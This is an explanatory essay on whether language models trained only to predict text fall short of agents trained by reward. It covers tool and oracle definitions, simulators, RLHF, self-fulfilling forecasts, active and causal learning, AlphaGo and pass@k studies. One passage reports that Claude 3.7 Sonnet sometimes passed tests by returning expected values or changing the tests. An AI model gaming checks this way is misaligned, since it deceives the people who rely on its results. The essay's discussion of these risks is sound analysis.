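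Patel replied that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point. A model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from, but one that has learned from people will solve some problems and can then improve through experience. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. On this view, human data limits what imitation can achieve alone, but not what people can build on it.

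### Data that people did not write

Next-token prediction does not require human data, so a limit that comes from training on human text does not apply to prediction in general. The chess model of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish's evaluations, and computer programs generated the training examples for integration and Lyapunov functions. Measurements of weather or DNA can also contain information that no person knew.

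Finzi and colleagues argue that a learner with limited computing power can gain information from data that programs generate. In Shannon's theory, a fixed calculation can't add information to its input, but they argue that this holds only for a learner with unlimited computing power. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a real learner can't work out their consequences immediately. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, gained a great deal from games that the rules and its training method had produced.

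They also showed that some generated data is useless. They trained models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under three different rules. Rule 15 produced simple patterns that the model learned quickly. Rule 30 produced results that looked random, and the model learned almost nothing. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly as the model found more structure. The three programs were almost equally short and needed the same computation, so the amount of generated data is a poor guide to its value.

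Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed raise a related objection to synthetic data in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They have a commercial interest in the argument, since they founded Oak Lab to build systems that learn continually from experience. Sutton calls using synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is vastly more complex than any program that imitates it. Javed adds that human experts have to decide which synthetic data is good, so their knowledge remains the bottleneck. When an interviewer mentioned self-driving cars trained largely in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators after comparing them with real driving. He would rather have a system learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

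A reliable checker can take over part of the experts' work. If a model has a 2% chance of solving each of 1,000 hard problems on a single attempt, it will solve about 640 of them given 50 independent attempts at each. If a program picks out the correct solutions, developers can train the model to predict them, and these may include solutions that no person ever wrote. The model still learns by prediction, but the selection adds information about which attempts worked, much as a reward does. Without a checker, developers could keep the model's most common answers, but this would preserve any error it makes consistently.

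Some answers are much harder to check than others. A program can check a formal proof without any physical test. Javed gives the harder example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. A simulator could reject some bad designs, but its makers would need to know how echoes behave around real walls and how the motors wear. Eventually the drone has to be tested in flight, and generating and filtering data then becomes a form of learning from experience.

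## What makes a model non-agentic, and do language models qualify?

Whether a language model is an agent depends on the definition, and researchers use several. Silver and Sutton want AI systems to act, observe the results and learn from them, which would make those systems agents. People often treat a language model as the opposite of an agent because it only returns text.

### Tools and oracles

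Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the line between tools and agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He criticized the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that any very capable AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it.

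Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that share a first step, calculating from existing data which action would maximise some quantity. A tool then explains the result to a person, along with other options that scored well, while an agent carries out the action. Most software separates calculating from executing, so he expected programmers to be able to choose the second step for very capable AI too. He saw no reason for a tool to deceive its user, since its instructions don't include making the quantity large in the real world.

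*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. This definition doesn't restrict the system's goals, so an oracle could have a goal and choose its answers to advance it. Karnofsky thought a tool was different because it had no aims that anyone needed to contain. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky instead classified Karnofsky's tool as a planning oracle that doesn't modify itself.

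A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the argument, found a difficulty in the tool's first step. To score an action, the program has to predict either what happens if people take the action or what happens if the program recommends it. Suppose a side road takes 20 minutes and the main road 30. A planner that considers only a single driver's trip recommends the side road to everyone, and 5,000 drivers jam it. The planner can avoid the jam by predicting the effect of its own recommendations, but then it chooses what to display based on how that will affect drivers. This brings it closer to being an agent, even though it still only displays routes.

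### The components of agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three components, each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness means favouring one outcome over another when all else is equal.

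They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they worry about, such as escaping human control, so removing one should prevent most of those dangers. They propose a system called Scientist AI that would estimate probabilities without having goals.

Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to pin down. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier trained with log loss has no goal, but that it acquires a preference if its developers give one class twice the weight of another. Suppose 40% of medical scans with a certain appearance show a tumour. The probability q that minimises the ordinary log loss is 0.4, whatever anyone would like the answer to be. If the developers count every tumour twice, the best value becomes

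q = (2 × 0.4) / (2 × 0.4 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57

and the classifier now rates a tumour as more likely than not. There may be good medical reasons for the extra weight, but it came from the developers and not from the scans. The classifier is still a long way from being an agent, because it can do nothing except output a number.

These definitions apply to different parts of a system. Karnofsky's definition depends on the code that handles the result, and the definition of an oracle depends on the ways its output can reach the world. A language model has more parts to consider. The training objective may reward only accurate prediction, while the trained network may learn to plan because planning helps it predict text by people who plan. One conversation may contain a character with a goal and the next may not. Developers can also add a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly,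 runs its text as commands and feeds back the results. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a language model is an agent and both be right, if one is judging the training objective and the other the whole system.

### A base model and its characters

The case for calling a language model an agent is weakest for a base model. Bengio and colleagues accept that learning to predict text doesn't by itself make a model goal-directed. A base model isn't quite a tool in Karnofsky's sense either, since it doesn't score possible actions for a user. If someone asks it how to repair a bicycle, it may continue with an answer, or with more questions, as if the text were an exam.

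Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, explains how a non-agentic model can still produce goal-directed text. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which do not share the aims of the people they govern. The same laws apply to people with opposite aims and to rocks, which have none. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra, and argues that a simulacrum can be an agent even if the simulator is not.

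For example, a base model can continue a transcript of two people haggling over a car. It writes arguments for a lower price on the buyer's lines and for a higher price on the seller's. These aims conflict, so they can't both be the network's own. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* adds that ChatGPT is a misleading first example because it hides how strange the underlying kind of model is.

Others, including the essayist Gwern Branwen, think this view understates what the model has learned. Agents wrote nearly all of its training text, so next-token training amounts to behaviour cloning from records of their choices. Gwern points out that language models write plans even when nobody asks them to, and that in 2020 it took only a few weeks for someone to connect GPT-3 to a command line and try to make it act by itself. Critics reply that a language model responds to its input and then stops,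 and shows no sign of a drive to change anything. Bengio and colleagues share part of Gwern's concern. They write that a model that imitates people is imitating agents, and that it may infer a goal not stated in the prompt and produce text that pursues it.

The two sides mostly agree about what the network can do and disagree about whether any goal belongs to the network itself. If one did, it should show up across many prompts, whichever character was speaking. The haggling example shows no such goal, so the simulator view describes a base model better. (Imitating agents doesn't make a model a competent agent either, since a cloned policy can drift, or mistake its own guesses for knowledge.)

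However, the distinction offers little protection once a scaffold runs commands from the model's output on a computer. If a fictional hacker in that output types a command that deletes files, the scaffold will delete real files.

### What reward training does to prediction

Developers often turn a base model into a chat model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people would probably rate highly. This gives the model a preference among outputs that wasn't in its original training text, so it usually becomes goal-directed by Bengio and colleagues' definition. It is still an oracle, because it acts only by answering.

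*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects next-token prediction. The study compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their RLHF versions. It measured perplexity, which converts the average log loss into a number of equally likely choices, so a loss of 3 bits per token is a perplexity of 8. The RLHF models predicted worse on web pages, scientific papers and news. They also predicted worse on conversations with chat assistants, the kind of text RLHF had prepared them to write. They still did worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection of text.

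On text they had generated, the RLHF models gave their top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On text written by people, the RLHF models were slightly less certain than the base models, so RLHF had not simply made them more confident on all text.

Li and colleagues then generated 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60 of an RLHF model's 100 answers, almost twice as many as for a base model. When asked how Python differs from JavaScript, the RLHF model repeated several long passages word for word and in the same order, with varied text in between. Li and colleagues call these passages anchor spans and suggest that they work like an outline, because a model that will almost certainly reach a given passage can prepare for it. As evidence, they found that a simple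 probe of a model's internal activations predicted the next few tokens more accurately for an RLHF model than for a base model. But repetitive text is easier to predict by any method, which weakens this evidence for planning.

They also argue that a network of limited size cannot avoid some trade-off between predicting and acting. A predictor has to preserve the uncertainty in its data, while an agent has to make its own future behaviour predictable in order to plan. Suppose half of all recipes for a dish start with the onions and half with the garlic. A predictor that gives each opening a probability of 50% loses 1 bit on every recipe. A cook's assistant that makes its next step predictable by giving onions 99% loses almost nothing on half of the recipes but 6.6 bits on the others, for an average of about 3.3 bits.

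This example shows that one set of probabilities can't serve both purposes for the same prompt. A large enough network could still do both jobs, by predicting when asked for a prediction and committing to a plan when asked to act. Li and colleagues failed to restore the lost accuracy with further training, but they conclude only that recovery is not trivial. They also cite a study from the same period in which prompting a base model reproduced only part of the narrowing. They tested models from just two families, and those models are now obsolete, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

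An agent also needs to predict the results of its own actions, which perplexity on documents doesn't measure. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) measures this ability in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The test keeps the history and the chosen action fixed, then compares the log probability of the true next observation with that of a mismatched one. A model that has become worse at predicting web pages could still do well on such a test.

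### A coding agent of 2026

A user gives a coding agent a task, such as fixing a program that fails its tests. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the model's context, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished. The system can edit files, run programs and often use the internet, so it has many more affordances than a chat model. The task and history stay in its context between steps, which gives it the lasting record that Bengio and colleagues think is needed to pursue a goal. Its goal comes partly from the user's request and partly from training that rewarded working code.

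By every definition above, this system is an agent. It becomes more like a tool, with no change to the network, if the scaffold requires a person's approval before running each command. Conversely, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn even a system designed to have no goals into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some aim, carrying out the answers and reporting what happened. An untuned base model would also work, because its continuation is roughly what a person with the stated goal would have written.

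Reward training may also make the model itself more like an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025. Anthropic found that the model sometimes passed a test by returning the expected value directly instead of solving the general problem, or by changing the test.

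Nobody asked for this behavior, but it is what one would expect from a network whose training rewarded passing tests. Human programmers take the same shortcuts, however, so the model could have learned them by imitation. The behavior also isn't evidence of a goal that lasts beyond the task. The page also argues that the companies are building agents deliberately because customers want them, which is harder to dispute.

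### Would a stronger predictor stay non-agentic?

A pure predictor could become much more capable than today's base models without anyone rewarding it for results. It is trained to minimise log loss on a fixed dataset. Its outputs can't change texts that already exist, so influencing the world can't lower the loss, however large the network becomes.

A larger network would still be better at predicting agents, and therefore at writing capable characters. The network itself might still have no goals, but a user who asked it to write as a brilliant strategist would get a more dangerous plan than a smaller network would produce.

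An older argument holds that powerful thinking requires goals. Yudkowsky wrote that even an AI that only answers questions would need goals to decide how to think, because it has to pick out good answers from a vast number of possibilities. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that ordinary software does such searches without becoming an agent. The argument is stronger for a model that writes a long chain of thought, since each step affects which ideas it considers next. But a base model only continues its reasoning as a person might. If developers reward it for chains that end in correct answers, it learns to write steps that lead to them, but it is then no longer a pure predictor.

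The training objective also doesn't fully determine the network, because two networks can predict the training text equally well and behave differently on unusual inputs. One of them might contain something like a goal that training never exposed, and a low loss can't rule this out. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a training objective with only one best solution, although they admit that a real network would only approximate it.

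The dataset is no longer fixed if a model's output enters later training data. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. People repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on that text. If the next model contains the same computation that produced the explanation, training strengthens that computation. A computation can therefore lower the loss by making the world's text more like its own output. According to the essay, the model doesn't need to want anything for this to happen. The effect is probably weak when models are trained years apart, but frequent retraining on recent text would strengthen it.

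### Forecasts that make themselves true

LessWrong's *Oracle AI* lists influence through predictions among the dangers that people have proposed for pure predictors. A bank run is a simple case. Depositors who expect a run withdraw their money, and enough withdrawals cause one. Suppose a widely trusted system publishes the probability p of a run, and the true probability then depends on what it published:

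chance of a run = 5% if p ≤ 50%, and 95% if p > 50%

Forecasts of 30% and 60% are both wrong, because publishing the first makes the chance 5% and publishing the second makes it 95%. The only accurate forecasts are 5% and 95%, and both are perfectly accurate. A system told only to be accurate has no reason to publish one over the other, but its choice largely decides whether the bank survives.

Log loss doesn't favour either forecast, since both have an expected loss of about 0.29 bits. But if a high forecast made a run 99% likely, publishing 99% would have an expected loss of only 0.08 bits. Developers who scored forecasts after publication and kept the systems with the lowest loss would then favour the ones that caused runs. They would be selecting systems for their effects on the world, even though they scored only accuracy.

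The outcome can also depend on where the forecast happens to start, even if the system pursues no goal. Suppose a system never considers its own influence and simply adjusts its forecast to match how often bank runs have followed. If it starts at 30%, it observes runs 5% of the time and moves down to 5%, but if it starts at 60%, it observes them 95% of the time and moves up to 95%.

Bengio and colleagues would solve this by asking the system for the probability in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. That question has one answer, so the system can no longer choose between futures. But the answer may be wrong about the real world. For example, if the chance of a bank run would be 20% without a forecast, the system reports 20%. If that reassures depositors, the actual chance might fall to 5%. Published forecasts like this would make the system look too pessimistic, so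 its developers would have to judge it on forecasts they had kept secret.

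## Does a model learn less if it cannot act to gather data?

A system that only predicts has to learn from whatever data people give it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that this makes it less intelligent than an agent and less useful to its customers. An agent can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and what to find out next, and Gwern expects each of these choices to improve what it learns.

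His main reason is that most data teach a learner very little. An image classifier with 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat gains almost nothing from another dog photo but could gain a lot from another cat photo. A fixed dataset mostly contains whatever was common when people collected it, while a learner that can choose its data gets the examples it lacks.

Gwern uses the word "action" broadly, to include attending to part of an input, using extra computation on a hard problem, picking training examples, designing the network and running experiments in the world. But a base model already uses attention, and it can use more computation on a problem by writing a longer chain of thought. Engineers and ordinary programs can pick the examples and design the network. Much of his evidence is therefore about flexible computation, which a model can have without pursuing any goal. Gathering new data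 is a clearer difference between agents and predictors.

### A proof that agents can't be worse

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent always does at least as well as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing but answer questions, as a tool does, so it can match the tool's performance and can do better when other actions help.

This compares the best possible systems, but a real agent has to learn when acting is worthwhile. Gwern himself says that the agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where actions are useless, and enough time to benefit from exploring elsewhere. Suppose a tool and an agent can each make 1,000 measurements, and the agent uses 200 of them to try ways of choosing measurements that turn out not to help. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of useful measurements, the agent's error is about 12% larger than the tool's.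 Gwern also accepts that agents are harder to build, may need more data and can take much more computation to train, but his claim is about the performance they eventually reach.

The proof doesn't show how large the advantage is either, and its size depends on the problem. The proof would still hold if the best agent beat the best tool on only one question in a billion. By the same reasoning, a network with extra layers can always match a smaller one by leaving those layers idle, but an engineer can't tell from this whether the layers are worth adding.

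### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. The standard example is a search for a threshold θ, an unknown number between 0 and 1. The learner can ask for the label of any point x. The label is 1 if x is at or above θ, and 0 if it is below. The aim is to locate θ to within 0.001.

If the points are random, the learner knows only that θ lies between the highest point labelled 0 and the lowest point labelled 1. With n random points, the gap between those two averages about 2/n, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 labels. If it can choose, it asks about 0.5, then about the middle of whichever half contains θ, and so on. Each label halves the gap, and ten are enough:

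2⁻¹⁰ = 1/1,024 < 0.001

*Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) gives the general rule that, to reach an error of ε, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels if the examples are random, but only about log(1/ε) if it chooses which examples to have labeled. For an error of one in a million, that is about a million labels compared with 20.

A model can learn from chosen labels without choosing them itself. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes a procedure that requests only log₂(m) + 1 labels but gives any ordinary method for learning thresholds the same accuracy as m random labels would. For 1,000 points in order, about 11 labels are enough to find where the 0s end and the 1s begin, which determines all the other labels. A few lines of code can run this search, and a pure predictor can then train on the resulting labels.

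Labelling randomly chosen examples also leads to the same answer eventually, so choosing the examples reduces the number of labels needed but doesn't let the model learn anything more. The reduction matters most when labelling takes a lot of work. Zhu mentions ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labelled photographs, which took 48,940 workers more than two years to label. Next-token prediction needs no such labels, so the more serious risk for a language model is that the text doesn't contain the examples it needs.

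### When choosing helps less

The advantage can disappear if the rule is slightly different. Suppose the label is 1 only inside a narrow interval somewhere between 0 and 1. A label of 0 at the midpoint doesn't show which side the interval is on, so halving no longer works. If the interval is 0.001 wide, the learner may have to try about 1,000 points before it finds one inside, which is no better than picking points at random. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) reports that most of the interesting families of rules behave this way in the worst case, even when every label is correct.

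A little prior knowledge can restore most of the advantage. If the learner knows that the interval is at least 0.1 wide, one of about ten evenly spaced points will fall inside it. Seven halvings then locate each end to within 0.001, for a total of about 24 labels.

Plain binary search also works badly with even a small amount of label noise, according to the survey *Active Learning* (2020). If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten labels in the threshold search are right only 35% of the time, and one early mistake sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of success to about 92%, but requires 50 labels. If the labels near the threshold are nearly random, this method needs far more, because it takes thousands of repetitions to tell a 51% chance from a 49% one.

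Hanneke and Yang studied a standard noise model that limits how often labels are close to coin tosses. They proved that, except at the model's extreme settings, active learning always needs fewer labels than passive learning once the required error is small enough. The saving may be much smaller than for a clean threshold. Zhu cites a classical result that active learning offers no improvement when noise is high, but this is too strong as a general rule. Zhu also shows that very large savings are possible again if the classifier may decline to answer when the odds are nearly even.

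Choosing data helps most when each useful observation depends on getting the earlier steps right. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip an object from recordings of random movements, which would probably contain no successful grips. Suppose a grip takes 20 movements with ten options for each. Random movements would get all 20 right about once in 10²⁰ tries. An agent that can see whether each movement worked can find the right ones in order, with at most ten tries for each, or 200 in total. If it learns only whether the whole grip succeeded, it has to guess blindly, much like moving at random.

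A single recording of a person gripping the object would show all 20 correct movements. The learner needs good data, but it doesn't need to collect it itself.

### What observation can't settle

In the threshold problem, a passive learner can make up for not choosing its data by getting more of it. More data isn't always enough when the question is about cause and effect.

Suppose X and Y are fair coins that agree 90% of the time. Both show 1 in 45% of cases, both show 0 in 45%, and each kind of mismatch occurs in 5%. Somebody might be tossing X while a machine copies the result onto Y with a 10% chance of error. The machine might instead copy Y onto X, or a hidden coin might determine both. All three arrangements produce the same pairs in the same proportions, so a perfect predictor has an average log loss of about 1.47 bits per pair under each, and no number of pairs would reveal which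 one produced them.

An intervention can distinguish them. If somebody turns X to 1 by hand and the machine copies X onto Y, then Y will be 1 with probability 0.9. If the machine copies Y onto X, changing X has no effect on Y, and the probability stays at 0.5. Setting Y by hand separates the remaining two explanations:

| | X causes Y | Y causes X | A hidden coin causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Y = 1 when X happens to be 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
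| Chance that Y = 1 when someone sets X to 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that X = 1 when someone sets Y to 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A few trials are usually enough to tell whether X causes Y. Suppose someone sets X to 1 ten times, and Y comes up as 1 on nine of those trials and as 0 on the other. Each 1 multiplies the odds that X causes Y by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the 0 multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Together, these results raise the odds by a factor of 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40.

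Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that the direction of cause can't be recovered from such proportions without further assumptions. Real records often contain more information than the proportions. If X always happens before Y, Y can't be the cause, though a hidden coin still could be. Somebody may also have changed the conditions during recording. Suppose the record includes a note that someone replaced X with a coin that shows 1 in 80% of tosses. If X causes Y, Y will now show 1 in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases instead of 50%. A model can learn from this change even though somebody else made it.

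### Other people's experiments

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, argued that a system that only fits observed data can learn only associations, whatever its training objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a model's training data may include experiments. The results of an experiment are still experimental evidence when a model reads about them instead of running the experiment itself.

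A model that uses this information gets a lower ordinary log loss. Suppose a paper reports that researchers repeatedly set X to 1 and then lists the values of Y. If X causes Y, a model that has learned this has an average loss of 0.47 bits per value. A model that predicts as if Y causes X gives each value a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit per value.

However, records of what people did don't always come from experiments. Suppose a drug halves the risk of death, from 40% to 20% for severe cases and from 4% to 2% for mild ones. If doctors give it only to severe cases, 20% of treated patients die, compared with 4% of untreated ones. The drug looks deadly because the doctors used what they knew about the patients to decide whom to treat, much as the expert with the two boxes acted on knowing where the prize was. Assigning the drug at random removes this problem. A model trained on medical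 text has to learn which reports describe randomized trials.

If no recorded experiment answers a question, someone has to run a new one, and the model can help only if it can identify which experiments would be informative.

### Learning how to experiment

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model can learn this skill by imitation. They used systems of five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links in each episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others. It was then told which variable to maximize and chose the best intervention for doing so. A transformer learned to predict the expert's actions from recordings.

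In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the model on systems in which D was the most important influence on E. The model ran its own experiments, found the new link and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

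Another version had ten variables, but only five mattered in each episode, and the model received a list of those five. It tested each relevant variable once and left the others alone, even when those five had never appeared together in training.

This task avoids the self-delusion that can mislead an imitator. The recording included every experiment the expert used to discover the links, so the expert had no private knowledge when it chose its final action. The model could therefore learn how to find things out instead of copying conclusions it had no way to reach.

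Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next token. In a text game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined which object earned a reward. Chinchilla wasn't told which property mattered, but it could change an object to make it unique in one property, then choose it and see whether it earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. When the third property mattered instead, Chinchilla could still discover this and use it, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

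Explanations can supply information that is missing from the observations. In one experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which property mattered. The researchers trained some models to predict the expert's actions along with explanations that mentioned only shape. When they later separated the three properties, these models tended to choose the object with the unique shape. Text written by people contains many such explanations, which may help language models learn about causes.

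These problems were small and well defined, with few possible experiments. A scientist also has to work out what the variables are and which are worth measuring. Lampinen and colleagues expect models trained through interaction to develop more robust strategies, and they don't claim that passive training is as good. Chinchilla is also long out of date, and developers train most of its successors with rewards as well as prediction.

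These models learned passively but acted during the tests. A person could instead carry out the interventions that such a model proposes and report the results, which would keep the model closer to a tool. The model would get the same information, but only as fast as the person could run the experiments.

### What capable agents must know

Richens and Everitt proved that any agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An agent adapts in this sense if it makes nearly the best possible choices after someone intervenes on the environment, given knowledge of what has changed. The closer its choices are to the best possible, the more accurate its causal model must be.

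A bet on the coins shows why good choices reveal causal knowledge. Someone sets X to 1 and offers the agent either 70 cents for certain or a dollar if Y is 1. The bet is worth 90 cents on average if X causes Y, so the agent should take it, but only 50 cents if Y causes X, so the agent should then choose the 70 cents. An observer could also work out the probability that Y is 1 by varying the certain payment until the agent switches. The proof is similar, but it varies the mixture of interventions instead of the payment.

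This theorem uses "agent" more broadly than usual. The proof applies to tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, so a program that classifies medical scans would count. A predictor that stayed accurate after all these changes would need a causal model too. The theorem doesn't require the system to have run experiments itself, but the system must get the information from somewhere. If the training data consist only of pairs of coins, no amount of training can make a predictor reliable after someone starts setting the coins by hand.

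Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change their environment. The agent must be able to pursue goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. An observer can then work out an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

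√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and about 0.0075 for goals of 10,001. So an agent competent at long tasks must have learned a lot about how its environment works.

The observer obtains the estimate by asking the agent to choose between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot that has to press an unreliable button 100 times could aim for at most 70 successes or for more than 70. Its choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve. The observer repeats the question with numbers other than 70, and the number at which the robot switches goals gives an estimate of how often the button works.

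Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception. Suppose one door leads to the garden 60% of the time and another 30%. An agent that has to reach the garden in one step picks the first door, but it would make the same choice if the chances were 90% and 10%. Its choices therefore don't reveal either probability, and it doesn't need to know them.

The proof of the 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, which is rarely true outside games and simulations. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of the state. The 2025 theorem shows that the agent's choices contain knowledge of its environment, but not that the agent uses this knowledge to plan.

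These theorems show that a capable agent must learn how its environment behaves. A good predictor of that environment has to learn the same thing, so the theorems don't show that predictors are at a disadvantage. Richens and colleagues trained their test agent on recordings of random actions in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. When trained on longer recordings, the agent could pursue longer goals, and the world model they extracted from its choices was more accurate. The agent chose none of this data. But because the actions were random, they didn't depend on anything hidden, so each one worked as a small experiment.

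Richens and colleagues also found that pursuing new goals can require less causal knowledge than adapting to a new environment. An agent may be able to pursue any goal without knowing whether X causes Y, as long as it knows how its actions affect the two together. But it needs to know which one causes the other when someone else changes how X or Y works. Likewise, a predictor that has only watched the two coins predicts no worse for not knowing the causal direction while the machine keeps running as before, but it can't tell what will happen to Y when a person first turns X over by hand.

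## Does training by reward add abilities that prediction lacks?

AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, is a clear case of a program that learned more from its own attempts than from records of people. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its training. DeepMind first trained a network on 30 million positions to predict the moves of human experts, and it chose the expert's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself and trained it on the results. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated people.

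The two kinds of training use almost the same calculation. To learn from a human move, gradient descent raises the log probability of that move. To learn from self-play, it adjusts the parameters for each move a that the network made in a position s, in proportion to

z × (gradient of log p(a | s))

Here z is +1 if the network went on to win and −1 if it lost. Training makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The value of z adds information about whether the moves worked, which is missing from a record of only the moves that humans played.

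The complete AlphaGo program also searched through possible continuations, and it played better when the network trained to imitate people suggested moves to search than when the reward-trained network did. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a range of promising moves, whereas reward training concentrates on the single best one.

A later program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The team also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. That network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting training.

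In a sense, AlphaGo Zero also learned by prediction. Before each move, it ran a search of 1,600 simulations, which produced better move probabilities than its network had given. The network then trained to predict those probabilities and the winner of the game. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the network trained to predict human moves because its search and self-play games provided better targets than human moves did.

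Developers train most current language models first by prediction and then by reward. If training by reward only brings out abilities the model learned from prediction, the base model already has most of the capability, and people might be able to elicit it with better prompts or sampling. If training by reward adds abilities, as it did in Go, a model trained only by prediction will be less capable than one also trained by reward.

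### Pass@k

Most of the evidence in this dispute uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, then

pass@100 = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The true chance per attempt is usually unknown. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard estimate. Researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from this pool include a correct one:

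pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in four attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of 1/4 into the first formula gives 0.44. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

A model's pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts, and it can improve at k = 1 while getting worse at large k. Suppose one model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, and another always solves six of them but never solves the other four. The first has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@100 of nearly 100%. The second scores 60% on both, so it is much more reliable on a single attempt but can solve fewer of the problems.

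### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after training with verifiable rewards. In this training, a program checks the model's final answer or runs its code, and the model gets a reward of 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The study covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, using models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

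The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they started from caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition-level mathematics problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Reward training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
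| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The models also solved mostly the same problems. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The reward-trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the reward-trained model solved only one that its starting model hadn't.

Yue and colleagues concluded from this that current reward training makes models find correct solutions more often but doesn't give them new ways to reason. The narrowing is less uniform than their conclusion suggests. On the 821 problems, models trained with three of the five other reward algorithms they tried scored above the base model at pass@256, by at most 0.6 points. The clear losses came with longer training.

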